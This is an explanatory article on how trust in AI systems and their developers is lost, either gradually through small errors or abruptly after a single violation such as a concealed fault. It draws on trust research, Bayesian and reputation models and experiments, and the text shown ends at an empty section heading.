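# How Trust in AI Systems and Their Developers Is Lost: Gradual Erosion and Single Violations

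## What trust in AI means and the two ways it can be lost

Trust in artificial intelligence is the willingness of people and institutions to depend on an AI system or its developer when they could lose something if it fails. Psychologists, management scholars and engineers study how this trust forms and, less often, how it breaks down. People can lose it gradually, through many small disappointments, or all at once, after a single serious violation.

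An accountant uses an AI assistant to summarise contracts. In March it gets a date wrong, in April it leaves out a clause, and a few weeks later it invents a section number. She corrects each mistake in a few minutes, without much thought. By September she is checking every line, and in October she stops using the program, although its mistakes are no worse than they were in April.

A hospital buys a system that ranks patients by urgency, and it seems to work well for two years. Then a newspaper reports that the system sent seriously ill patients to the back of the queue in its first month, and that managers at the company that sold it knew, fixed the fault and told nobody. The hospital switches the system off the same week because it no longer trusts the company, even though the software is no worse than before.

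### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998), in *Not so different after all*, looked for common ground between the disciplines that study trust. They defined trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability" based on positive expectations of another party's intentions or behavior. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, adopt this definition for AI. They note that trust requires vulnerability, so someone with little to lose from a classifier's errors may feel confident in it without trusting it.

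Three years before the paper by Rousseau's group, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) also defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. Under that definition, the accountant has largely stopped trusting her assistant by September, though she still uses it every day.

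In September, she relies on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, and much later work follows this distinction. People can easily have one without the other. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of AI tools' hallucinations and weak mathematics but kept using them. "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option," one said. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) points out that an employee may follow a system's output because office procedure leaves no alternative, or may think well of the system and still decline its advice on a particular task. The number of people who use a system is therefore a poor measure of how many trust it.

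Trustworthiness belongs to the other side of the relationship. It is the set of qualities in the trusted party that would justify trust, and Mayer and colleagues found three that recur across the older literature:

- Competence (they call it ability) is skill within some domain. It does not carry over automatically: a good analyst may be a poor negotiator.
- Good will (benevolence) is the wish to do well by the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
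- Integrity is adherence to principles which that person finds acceptable. A firm that pursues profit at all costs may be perfectly consistent, but customers who reject the principle will not credit it with integrity.

The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one may be enough to undermine trust. The accountant's assistant lacks competence, while the hospital's supplier has shown competence, including in the repair, but has failed on integrity. A failure is a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of ability, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to a breach of principle. That judgment can change as people learn more. A chatbot's wrong answer looks like an honest limitation until someone learns that the company knew about it and sold the product anyway.

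It is unclear whether software can have good will. Philosophers widely hold that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", and according to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. AI safety researchers disagree about whether to treat AI systems that way. Lee and See took a more practical approach, arguing that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so users can still ask what it is for. If they are right, most questions about good will and integrity are really about the developer (the company that builds the model) or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use).

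### Who trusts whom

Mayer and colleagues thought the question "Do you trust them?" was incomplete without "trust them to do what?" With AI, one also has to ask who "they" are. A patient in the invented hospital might trust the ranking system, the hospital that deploys it, the company that developed it or AI in general, but not necessarily all of them. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators are not interchangeable. A single conversation can also involve several trusted parties. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), participants in a simulated course-advising session with AI support gave separate ratings to the human advisor, the AI assistant and the two as a pair.

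Trust in one of these parties can also affect trust in another. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) observes that confidence in a vendor can carry over to the assistant it sells, and presumably a loss of confidence can too. Spillover is the loss of trust in other companies or systems after one company's failure. Its extent probably depends on what people can see. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could watch each controller work, while newspaper readers, who can't, have less reason to distinguish one company's product from another's.

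Users base their trust in AI mainly on personal experience. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) analysed 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2025. Personal experience, which the study counted separately from media or expert reports, was the most frequent reason people gave for trusting or distrusting generative AI. The sample leans heavily towards people who use these tools and like to talk about them, so the findings apply more to users than to anyone else.

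The wider public has less experience with AI and depends more on the news and on what other people say. Such secondhand information can substitute surprisingly well for experience. Lee and See cite an experiment on alarm systems. False alarms normally make people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

Regulators have filings, inspections and the memory of past dealings with a company. They can also compel answers, so their trust shows partly in how much they choose to check. Mayer and colleagues treat monitoring as a sign that someone is declining to take a risk. A regulator who accepts a developer's own test results is taking a greater risk on that developer than one who sends inspectors to repeat the tests.

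The same failure can reach some of these audiences more than others. No reporter or official will investigate the accountant's wrong date, but the hospital's supplier can lose the trust of the public and the regulator in a day, including many people who never encountered the fault. A starting guess, then, is that slow losses of trust are more common among users and sudden losses are more common among people who hear about AI secondhand.

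### Gradual erosion and threshold events

Gradual erosion is a loss of trust spread over many small events, none of them decisive. With one fewer bad summary, the accountant would still have left, perhaps a week later. A threshold event is a single event after which trust, or behaviour that depends on it, changes abruptly. The hospital, for example, would have kept its system if the newspaper report had not appeared.

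The same process can produce both kinds of loss. In Mayer and colleagues' model, the outcome of each act of trust updates the truster's view of the other party's competence, goodwill and integrity, which then affects the next decision to trust. Trust can therefore erode through many small updates or fall in a threshold event, when one update is very large. Psychologists and decision theorists have several explanations for why one update can be so large, including the extra weight people give to bad news and what a single lie implies about conduct nobody has seen.

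How long a loss of trust lasts depends on more than the number of failures. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the machine works as before, from chronic ones, which leave it permanently worse. Trust falls after an acute failure and then recovers. After a chronic failure, it keeps falling until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it, and then they can regain some trust in the machine.

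Researchers have studied how trust breaks down less than how it forms. *When Trust Breaks* (Meywirth, Janson and Söllner, 2026) criticizes information systems research for this gap. From 62 studies, it derives a sequence of four stages: an incident, the truster's attempt to make sense of it, the violator's reaction, and a recalibrated level of trust. The sequence fits the hospital example well but the accountant example less well, because no incident called for an explanation and nobody at the company knew there was anything to react to.

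### How belief can slide while behaviour jumps

An abrupt change in what people do is weak evidence of an abrupt change in what they think. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and act on the trust only if it is greater. The same moderate trust might be enough for a holiday itinerary but too little for a tax return. Under this rule, the accountant's trust could have declined steadily from March to October, and she would still have stopped on one particular day.

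Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put a version of the idea into equations. At each step *n*, an operator's trust *T* is a weighted average of its previous value and the operator's current belief *B* about what the automation can do, plus random noise:

*T*(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × *T*(*n* − 1) + *s* × *B*(*n*) + noise

The weight *s* sets how fast trust responds to new information. Operators' confidence in their own manual control follows the same rule, and their preference for the automation is trust minus self-confidence. Operators stop using the automation only when this difference falls below −θ, and resume using it only when it rises above +θ.

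Suppose an operator's self-confidence stays at 0.6 and θ is 0.27, the value Gao and Lee chose to match their data. The operator then stops using the automation when trust falls below 0.33 and resumes only when it rises above 0.87. Between those values, whether the operator uses the automation depends on whether they were already using it. Of two operators who both trust it at 0.6, one may still be using it while the other, who stopped earlier, has not resumed.

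The data came from 24 people running a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials, with faults that grew as the trials went on. Within a trial, operators tended to use automatic control either the whole time or not at all. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in the four experimental conditions. When Gao and Lee set θ to zero for one condition, the simulated operators kept switching between modes, and the variance explained fell from 79 per cent to 6 per cent.

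This is good evidence that a gap between the two thresholds matters in that task, but Gao and Lee tuned the model partly by searching for values that fit the same data. The plant also offered only two options, automatic and manual. Chatbot users, by contrast, can stop asking legal questions and still ask for recipes, so their reliance may shrink in several steps.

Lee and See report some evidence that trust drops quite rapidly once a machine's reliability falls below a certain level. Estimates of that level range from 60 to 90 per cent, depending on the system. They also suggest that trust may not recover fully when reliability does, partly because people who have stopped using a system often cannot see whether it has improved.

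Aggregate figures can therefore mislead about how trust was lost. If a thousand users each quit abruptly, but on different days, the usage chart shows a gradual decline. A trivial outage can drive most users away within a week if a year of irritation has already brought them close to quitting, and the outage will look like the cause.

### When losing trust is a gain

In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See use the case to illustrate overtrust, which is trust that exceeds what a system can do. Too little trust can also do harm. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential benefits of automation.

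So a fall in trust is a loss only if the trust was deserved. For two years the hospital had trusted its supplier more than the facts warranted, and the newspaper report corrected that. The supplier did the damage earlier, when it hid the failure. The accountant is right to check her summaries. She is right to give up the assistant altogether only if checking its work takes up all the time it saves her, and she may never have worked out whether it does. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) raises the same worry about warnings, because lowering people's trust may lead them to avoid a system completely without helping them judge better when to use it.

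Pessianzadeh and colleagues, following earlier work, treat distrust as an active expectation of unreliability, deception or harm, which is more than low trust. A person who has never heard of a company neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrust is warranted when the evidence supports the expectation, and a developer that tries to talk people out of warranted distrust is asking them to believe something the evidence doesn't support.

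### What each kind of study can detect

Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. Freel and colleagues showed 364 people a series of 14 images, each with a classifier's verdict, and randomly varied whether the classifier made a single mistake at the start, at the end, somewhere in between, or not at all. Because of this random assignment, a difference in trust between the groups points to the mistake as the cause. But the study took about 14 minutes, and participants rated their trust after the last image, so a design like this can't show trust eroding over a year.

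Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a class session with GitHub Copilot, and again after a ten-day project. Average trust rose both times, but after the project students stressed that a competent programmer has to verify or correct the output, a reservation that had been less prominent after the class session. Ten days is still a short period, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) reports that controlled studies over repeated sessions are generally limited by their short duration and by participants who behave differently because they know they are being logged. It adds that AI providers keep most records of ordinary use private.

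*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that even when researchers have conversation logs, they can read what a user typed next but learn little about what the user privately believed or later decided. The accountant closed a window and left no message, so usage figures would show the day she left, but not the months of falling trust before it.

Pollsters ask people directly what they believe, including people who have never used the product. A yearly poll with stable wording can detect slow drift, but it cannot show which of the year's events changed the answers, and it will miss a collapse in trust that reverses before the next round. Dated social media posts can be matched to events more closely, and Pessianzadeh and colleagues did find shifts in opinion around major model releases. But their categories are rough. They give a complaint that GPT-4 was slow and kept returning errors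 as an example of distrust, and the five people who labelled each post agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Regulators' case files can cover one company for years, and they often record why an official stopped trusting what the company said. But officials write down many of those reasons to justify decisions they have already made, and the files are much thinner for companies that regulators never had reason to doubt.

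## Theory: when one failure should outweigh many successes

The accountant abandoned her assistant only after several mistakes, while the hospital dropped its supplier after one newspaper report. Both reactions can be reasonable, because how far a failure should lower trust depends on what it is evidence of. A cover-up is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a wrong date is of incompetence. Psychologists have described how people weigh such evidence, and probability theory and economics provide ways to calculate how much weight it deserves.

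### Why a lie counts for more than a mistake

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that people hold rough assumptions about which behaviour goes with which character. One of these, which they called a hierarchically restrictive schema, is the assumption that people at one end of a trait can behave in only a narrow range of ways, while people at the other end can behave in almost any way. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) used this idea in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* to predict when an apology would work better than a denial.

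For ability, the restriction applies to unskilled people, who can only perform badly. A skilled person can perform well, but can also perform badly for lack of effort or opportunity. A good performance therefore shows skill, while a bad one could come from anyone. People see someone who has hit one home run as a home-run hitter, even after that person strikes out. Brown and Trafimow (2017), in *Evolutionary Influences on Attribution and Affect*, give the example of a basketball player who misses a slam dunk. Onlookers can't conclude that the player lacks the ability, because even Michael Jordan sometimes missed.

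People assume that an honest person will not cheat in any situation, whereas a dishonest person will cheat or behave well depending on the incentives and on who is watching. On this assumption, a single dishonest act is enough to show that someone is dishonest, but an honest act doesn't show that someone is honest, because a dishonest person might have done the same. Kim and colleagues give the example that embezzling once makes someone an embezzler, even if years pass without another theft.

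*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which Reeder and later colleagues tested these assumptions. Participants thought a very dishonest person would be more likely to try to act very honestly for a reward than a very honest person would be to try to act very dishonestly. They also thought a very intelligent person could pretend to be very unintelligent, but doubted the reverse.

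By this reasoning, the assistant's invented section number is like a strikeout, and the supplier's silence is like the embezzlement. The schemas also imply that trust in ability is easier to regain than trust in honesty. If the assistant correctly summarised a run of difficult contracts, that would be good evidence that it is capable. But a run of honest reports from the supplier would be poor evidence of honesty, because a dishonest company under scrutiny would file them too.

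The effect of a single lapse in good will depends on the kind of lapse. Brown and Trafimow group loyalty with honesty, so one disloyal act is enough to mark a person as disloyal. Observers are slower to judge friendliness and charity. A rude reply may come from a bad mood or from provocation, so they want to know the circumstances, or see more examples, before they draw a conclusion. A curt help desk should therefore reduce trust in a company gradually. If customers discover that the company has sold their private conversations, they are more likely to see disloyalty and to judge the company on that one act.

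A bad act seems to outweigh good ones only when it is serious. Rusconi and colleagues found the opposite pattern for moderate traits. Their participants thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. If people expect decent actors to lapse now and then, a small lapse is weak evidence against them. The same paper describes an experiment by Wojciszke's group in which extreme bad acts, such as causing an accident and running away, outweighed extreme good ones. The effect disappeared with moderate acts, such as pushing to the front of a queue.

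Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, did not find the asymmetries in judgments of everyday behaviour. Seventy-two students read about ten acts by each of eight fictional neighbours, one act at a time, and rated the neighbour's warmth after each. On a 100-point scale, ratings rose by about 19 points for mostly warm neighbours and fell by about 22 for mostly cold ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second experiment, on competence, gave similarly balanced results, and a third that combined the two dimensions did not reproduce the asymmetries either. The acts were mild, and a false excuse about a late bus counted as only "fairly cold". Concealing that a medical system had endangered patients is far more serious, so these experiments are better evidence about how people judge a slightly flattering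 advertisement than about how they judge the hospital's supplier.

### How expectations change the cost of a failure

Expectancy violations theory concerns how far an act departs from what people expected, rather than what it implies about character, as in Reeder and Brewer's schemas. The communication researcher Judee Burgoon began to develop the theory in the late 1970s. She first studied personal space, particularly how people react when someone stands closer than they expect, and the theory later grew to cover other behaviour.

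It holds that people enter an encounter with expectations based on the other person's characteristics, the relationship and the setting. Some of these are predictive and concern what usually happens. A husband who washes the dishes every evening breaks a predictive expectation if he leaves them one night. Others are prescriptive and concern what ought to happen, such as the expectation that the police will record a reported crime. Conduct outside the expected range arouses people and shifts their attention from the message to its sender. They then appraise the violation by working out what it means and whether it is better or worse than what they expected.

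The shift of attention could matter a good deal for AI. A user who has been skimming an assistant's answers may, after one glaring error, start to examine the assistant itself. Closer checking will turn up mistakes the user would have missed before, so the assistant will seem to be getting worse even if its error rate has not changed.

How people regard the violator affects the appraisal. Burgoon calls this communicator reward valence, which covers a person's good and bad attributes and their power to reward or punish in future. It guides how people interpret ambiguous behaviour. An employee may ask an unexpectedly sullen boss whether something is wrong, but may snap back at a disliked colleague who is bad-tempered. Similarly, a user who likes an assistant and depends on it might excuse an error that would make a newcomer stop using it.

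Being liked may give less protection when the failure is moral. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* argues that moral information should moderate the effect of liking on judgements of character, because moral information dominates every stage of forming an impression.

These parts of the theory imply that a failure should reduce trust more when expectations were high. Suppose two people see a program get the same tax question wrong, and one had expected it to be right 95 per cent of the time and the other only 60 per cent. The failure is a larger violation for the first person, who should therefore lose more trust. The theory also holds that conduct worse than expected produces a worse outcome than conduct that merely confirms a low expectation, so the first person could end up thinking less of the program than the second does. *Contrast bias, not confirmation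 bias, shapes daily impression updating* is broadly consistent with this, since a contrast bias would exaggerate the gap between new information and an earlier impression.

A good reputation therefore has two opposite effects. It raises expectations, which makes a failure more shocking, and it leads people to interpret unclear facts more charitably. A respected developer will probably get more patience than others after an ambiguous incident and less after an unmistakable one. But the theory doesn't specify how large either effect is, and applying it to software is an extension, since Burgoon developed it for interactions between people.

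### Reliability: a worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a failure should reduce trust when the only question is how often a system works. The numbers in this example and the next one, on honesty, are illustrative.

A Beta distribution represents someone's belief about an unknown success rate. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and the expected success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A person with no idea how reliable the system is starts with both parameters equal to 1, which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible (a uniform prior). Each success then adds 1 to *a*, and each failure adds 1 to *b*.

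After 18 successes and 2 failures, *a* is 19 and *b* is 3, so the expected reliability is 19/22, or 0.86. One more failure lowers it to 19/23, or 0.83. For a user who has seen only two successes, the estimate is 3/4, or 0.75, and one failure lowers it to 3/5, or 0.60. The same failure lowers this user's trust about four times as much because the user has less other evidence.

The starting parameters can also represent expectations that people bring from advertising or friends. The sum of the parameters measures how firmly someone holds those expectations.

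| Belief before the failure | *a*, *b* | Expected reliability | After one failure | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes, no earlier opinion | 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 18 successes and 2 failures, no earlier opinion | 19, 3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| High hopes, loosely held | 9, 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Middling hopes, loosely held | 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| High expectations after long experience | 90, 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

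The calculation supports part of the prediction from Burgoon's theory. Among people who hold their expectations equally firmly, those who expect more lose more trust (0.08 in the table, against 0.05), but they still end with more trust (0.82 against 0.45). If an experiment found that they ended with less trust than those who expected less, this kind of learning could not account for that result, and the disappointment Burgoon described would be a better explanation.

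The table also shows that if users expect 90 per cent reliability because of a launch video, the developer loses about nine times as much trust from the first error as it would if they had come to expect that figure through long use.

Even in this model, failures and successes don't have equal weight. If *m* is the expected reliability and *n* is *a* + *b*, a failure lowers the estimate by *m*/(*n* + 1), and a success raises it by (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1). At 0.86, a failure moves the estimate more than six times as far as a success. This is unbiased, because the user also expects successes to be more than six times as common. Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create, could therefore describe some people who are reasoning well.

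In this model, a failure after a long good record lowers trust only slightly rather than making it collapse, because someone who thinks of reliability as a rate has already allowed for some errors. Trust that rests on competence should then erode gradually, at least after the first few uses. But the model assumes that the rate is constant. If a software update has just made the system worse, a user who gives old successes full weight will notice too slowly. This is one reason why the trust models that researchers fit to data often give recent experience more weight.

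### Honesty: a worked example

Judging a developer's honesty means working out whether it is the honest or the dishonest kind. Suppose a regulator initially believes that a developer is honest with probability 0.9. In any period, an honest developer will appear to have concealed something with probability 0.005, perhaps because a lawyer delayed a letter or an engineer misfiled a report. For a dishonest developer the probability is 0.1, so it still looks clean nine times out of ten, because it has nothing to hide or because nobody finds out.

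Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds. The starting odds of honesty are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. A clean period multiplies them by 0.995/0.9, or about 1.106. An apparent concealment multiplies them by 0.005/0.1, or one twentieth.

| Record so far | Odds of honesty | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
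| 20 clean periods | 67 to 1 | 0.985 |
| Then one apparent concealment | 3.3 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Then a second | 0.17 to 1 | 0.14 |

Twenty clean periods add less than 0.09 to the regulator's confidence, and a single concealment lowers it by more than twice that. Reversing that drop would take about 30 more clean periods. Unlike an error in the reliability example, a concealment still lowers confidence sharply after a long good record, because an honest developer would so rarely conceal anything.

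The two concealments are equally strong evidence, since each divides the odds by 20, but the first lowers the probability by about 0.22 and the second by 0.63. When a regulator is almost certain, even strong evidence leaves much of that confidence intact, and the next piece arrives when the regulator is already in doubt. An abrupt loss of trust may therefore follow a second offence, and someone who looked only at that offence would overstate its importance.

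The clean record does offer some protection. If the first concealment had come at the start, the probability would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.31.

The result depends heavily on how often an honest developer would look guilty. If that happened only once in 10,000 periods, one concealment after 20 clean periods would lower the regulator's probability that the developer is honest from about 0.99 to 0.07. This is close to what Reeder and Brewer's schema implies, since people who hold it assume that honest people never cheat. But if honest developers looked guilty in one period out of 20, because the press often printed false accusations, the same event would lower the probability only from 0.96 to 0.93. A sudden loss of trust thus requires evidence that an innocent party would hardly ever produce, while frequent, unreliable accusations cause a slower decline.

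### What reputation models add

In both examples, the system or developer behaves in a fixed way while others watch. Economists have built models in which the trusted party knows it is being watched and adjusts its behavior.

*Public trust and government betrayal* (Phelan, 2006) models households that decide in each period whether to produce goods. The government then taxes their output at a normal rate or confiscates all of it. The government is either unable to confiscate or opportunistic, and households can't tell which. They produce only when they think confiscation is unlikely enough. Because only an opportunistic government can confiscate, a single confiscation reveals its type.

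If governments never changed, households that had suffered one confiscation would never produce again. Phelan assumes instead that one type of government occasionally replaces the other without the households seeing it, so some hope survives a betrayal. For a while afterward, an opportunistic government unpredictably alternates between betraying households and behaving well, and each quiet period raises their trust only a little. If it betrayed them every time, they would take one quiet period as proof of good character, and the government could gain an excellent reputation with little sacrifice. Betrayal would carry no penalty if the government behaved well every time.

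Some illustrative numbers show how slow this is. Let households need a belief of at least 0.8 that the government is trustworthy before all of them are sure to produce, and let each type have a 2 per cent chance of replacement per period. Just after a betrayal, belief stands at 0.02. In Phelan's equilibrium, each quiet period during the recovery then changes it as follows:

new belief = old belief × (0.96/0.8) + 0.02

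After six periods without a betrayal, belief has reached only 0.26, and it takes twelve to pass 0.8. Another betrayal at any point sends it back to 0.02. Households are right to be cautious after a betrayal, because they face a 20 per cent chance of another in each period of the recovery. Once trust is complete, that chance drops to 2 or 3 per cent, because an opportunistic government would probably have revealed itself by then.

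The model accounts for sudden loss and slow recovery of trust, but Phelan concedes that it cannot reproduce cases where trust falls before any betrayal, which sometimes happens. Phelan conjectures that the model could do so if the government's need for money visibly varied, because households would then become wary when they saw a fiscal crisis coming. A developer's customers might similarly become wary if they learned that it was running out of cash.

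Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), in *Reputation for Quality*, ask how the kind of news people receive shapes a firm's reputation. In their model, a firm sells a product of high or low quality, and the quality depends on the firm's past investment. Customers see neither the investment nor the quality. The firm's reputation, *x*, is the probability customers assign to the quality being high.

In the case of conclusive bad news, only a low-quality product can suffer a public breakdown, and such breakdowns arrive at an average rate μ. As long as none occurs, reputation changes at the rate

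d*x*/d*t* = λ(η − *x*) + μ*x*(1 − *x*)

The first term covers changes in quality, where λ is the rate at which old quality becomes obsolete and η, between 0 and 1, is how much customers believe the firm is investing. The second term is the reputation a firm gains while nothing goes wrong. If quality is fixed, only the second term remains. If a bad product also breaks down once a year on average, a firm would need almost three years without a breakdown to raise its reputation from 0.5 to 0.95, and one breakdown would then reduce it to zero.

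Other news is continuous and noisy, such as customers' reports about a car's build quality or a telephone company's service. No single report shows conclusively whether quality is high or low. Reputation fluctuates, but it tends to rise if quality is high and fall if it is low. The size of each step is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the current reputation, so a given piece of news moves a reputation of 0.95 about a fifth as far as it moves one of 0.5. A leading firm whose product has deteriorated will therefore lose reputation slowly at first, then faster as doubt grows. The accountant's experience fits this pattern.

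In this model, reputation builds slowly and falls suddenly only when the conclusive news is bad. When the conclusive news is good, as when an actor wins an Oscar or a biotechnology trial succeeds, reputation jumps and then drifts down until the next success. The asymmetry depends on the news people receive, so it can differ between audiences. A developer's users get a stream of noisy evidence from their own work, while a regulator may hear little until something goes badly wrong.

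A collapse can also change how the firm behaves afterwards. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when customers learn from breakdowns, firms with good reputations have the strongest reasons to invest because they have the most to lose. After a breakdown, a firm may stop investing, and because customers expect this, its reputation stays at zero. This is bleaker than Phelan's model, in which trust slowly recovers. As support, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite Cabral and Hortaçsu's study of eBay, in which sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave. But the first complaint may have come when a seller was already getting worse.

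A clean record is harder to interpret when a firm can hide bad news. Hauser (2023), in *Censorship and Reputation*, adds this possibility to the model. If customers believe the firm suppresses a share π of its bad news, the credit it earns from silence falls from μ*x*(1 − *x*) to μ(1 − π)*x*(1 − *x*). If they believe it hides all its bad news, it earns no credit from silence. The 20 clean periods in the honesty example would be worthless as evidence to a regulator who thought concealment could never be detected.

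Hauser finds that if hiding bad news is cheap compared with improving the product, the firm never invests and cannot maintain a reputation. If hiding it is moderately expensive, the firm may prefer to make a good product so that it has nothing to hide, and high quality can last. When hiding is impossible, some firms do well, while others have early bad luck and fall into what Hauser calls a reputation trap. But customers in this model never find out what the firm concealed, so the model leaves out the risk of discovery, which is how the hospital's supplier lost its customer.

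Trust can also collapse without any conclusive news. Velasco and Funk, in *Institutional Fragility, Breakdown of Trust*, try to explain social unrest in Chile with a model in which trust in government institutions can disappear overnight. Effective government encourages trust, and trust makes government more effective, so a decline in either can cause a decline in the other. An AI developer could face a similar spiral if it lost customers whose payments and error reports it needed to improve its product. A small disappointment might then cause a large loss of trust, out of proportion to the evidence about the product.

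### Where people depart from the calculations

Few people update their beliefs by multiplying odds. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, relative to how informative the signals were. This pattern appeared in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets.

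If the same holds for trust in AI, the difference between gradual and sudden loss should be smaller than the worked examples suggest. One more error after 20 uses is a weak signal, so users may lower their estimate of the system by more than the 0.04 that Bayes' rule implies. A concealment is a strong signal, so the regulator's estimate may stay above the 0.77 that Bayes' rule gives.

In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two people who could earn money by giving someone else painful electric shocks. The "good" person demanded far more money per shock than the "bad" one. The researchers matched the two sets of choices so closely that an ideal Bayesian would have learned equally well about both. Participants were still less certain about the bad person and revised their opinion of that person more readily. A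 separate group that judged basketball players showed no such difference between players of high and low skill.

Participants who were uncertain about the bad person still trusted that person less. In one experiment where they could entrust money to each person, they gave the good one about twice as much. But their uncertainty suggests that a bad moral impression can soften if better behaviour follows, whereas Reeder and Brewer's schema implies that good behaviour should count for little. The severity of the acts may explain part of the disagreement. Siegel and colleagues deliberately used acts that were not definitive of character, and they acknowledge that earlier work on extreme acts such as theft found that bad behaviour carried more weight than good. Their participants also had to keep watching how each person behaved, whereas a hospital that has switched off a system sees little of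 its supplier's later conduct.

### When an AI error can be read either way

The two worked examples treat competence and honesty separately, but people may be unsure which of the two a mistake reflects. Suppose a legal research assistant cites a case that does not exist, although its developer advertised it as free of invented citations. A lawyer who uses it starts with a belief of 0.985 in the developer's honesty, as in the worked example. If she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the developer concealed the problem, her belief falls to about 0.93, the weighted average of the two possibilities. It falls to 0.88 if she thinks the chances are even, and to 0.77 if she is sure of concealment. Her trust can therefore decline in steps as leaked emails and former employees' accounts make concealment seem more likely, even though the system has made only one mistake.

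The lenient half of Reeder and Brewer's schema may not apply to machines, either. People forgive an able person's poor performance because effort and opportunity vary. Software does not get tired or lose interest, so a user may reason that a program that fails once has a defect and will fail again under the same conditions. That reasoning is sound for a pocket calculator, where one wrong sum is enough reason to throw it away. Someone who likewise thinks an AI system either works or is broken does not hold the spread of beliefs that the Beta distribution describes. A single wrong answer can then end their trust as abruptly as a lie would, even if they don't suspect dishonesty.

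## Experiments with a single error

Several research groups have tested whether one wrong answer ends people's trust or only lowers it. They showed participants an AI system that made one mistake, or a few of the same kind, and asked them how much they trusted it. Trust usually falls moderately, and it falls more if the mistake is serious and recent. In the one experiment where researchers kept measuring trust after the mistake, it had almost recovered a round later.

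### One false alarm in fourteen images

In the classifier experiment by Freel and colleagues, some of the 364 participants played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children from harmful pictures on social media. The only error they could see was a false alarm, in which the classifier flagged something harmless as dangerous. The researchers had first asked 117 other people which of 30 such mistakes they considered severe. They varied the error's severity, its timing and the setting across 16 groups of about 23 people each, including control groups that saw no error.

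On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the mild ones. Both averages appear to include the control groups, which would understate the gap among people who saw an error. If the control groups all gave similar ratings, that gap would be about 0.32. This is still a small difference, and when the researchers excluded the control groups, the effect of severity was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043).

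Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one did. In the military setting, people who ended on a severe error trusted the classifier 0.85 points less than the matching control group. Those who ended on a mild error trusted it slightly more than people who had seen no error, but the difference was less than 0.11 points and is probably chance. A mild error therefore did not measurably reduce trust in that setting, even when it was the last thing participants saw. Freel and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that trust drops by the same amount after any noticeable error, but their own results count against this.

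Differences between individual groups were significant only in the military setting, and the researchers conclude that people are more forgiving when the stakes seem lower. The evidence for this is weak. On social media, the group that ended on a severe error still scored 0.55 points below its control group. A real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance with so few people per group and a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Setting was not a significant factor in the overall analysis either. Participants' written comments support the conclusion better, since the social media groups expressed distrust less often.

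One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The reliability calculation in the theory section counts errors without accounting for their severity, but someone who learns that a classifier's rare mistakes could lead to deaths has good reason to trust it less.

The effect of timing is harder to interpret. In the same calculation, 13 correct labels and one wrong one give an expected reliability of 14/16, or 0.88, wherever the wrong one falls. Participants evidently gave a severe error more weight if it was recent. But people who saw the error first then saw 13 correct labels before rating the classifier, and some changed their minds. One wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". The 2.72 rating, by contrast, was given just after the error, when trust was likely lowest. That group did not rate the classifier again after seeing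 more correct labels, so it is unclear whether late errors do more lasting damage than early ones. Robot experiments that Freel and colleagues review have conflicting results. In one, failures at the end of a task did the most harm, and in another, severe failures at the start did.

### A bad investment tip and the round after it

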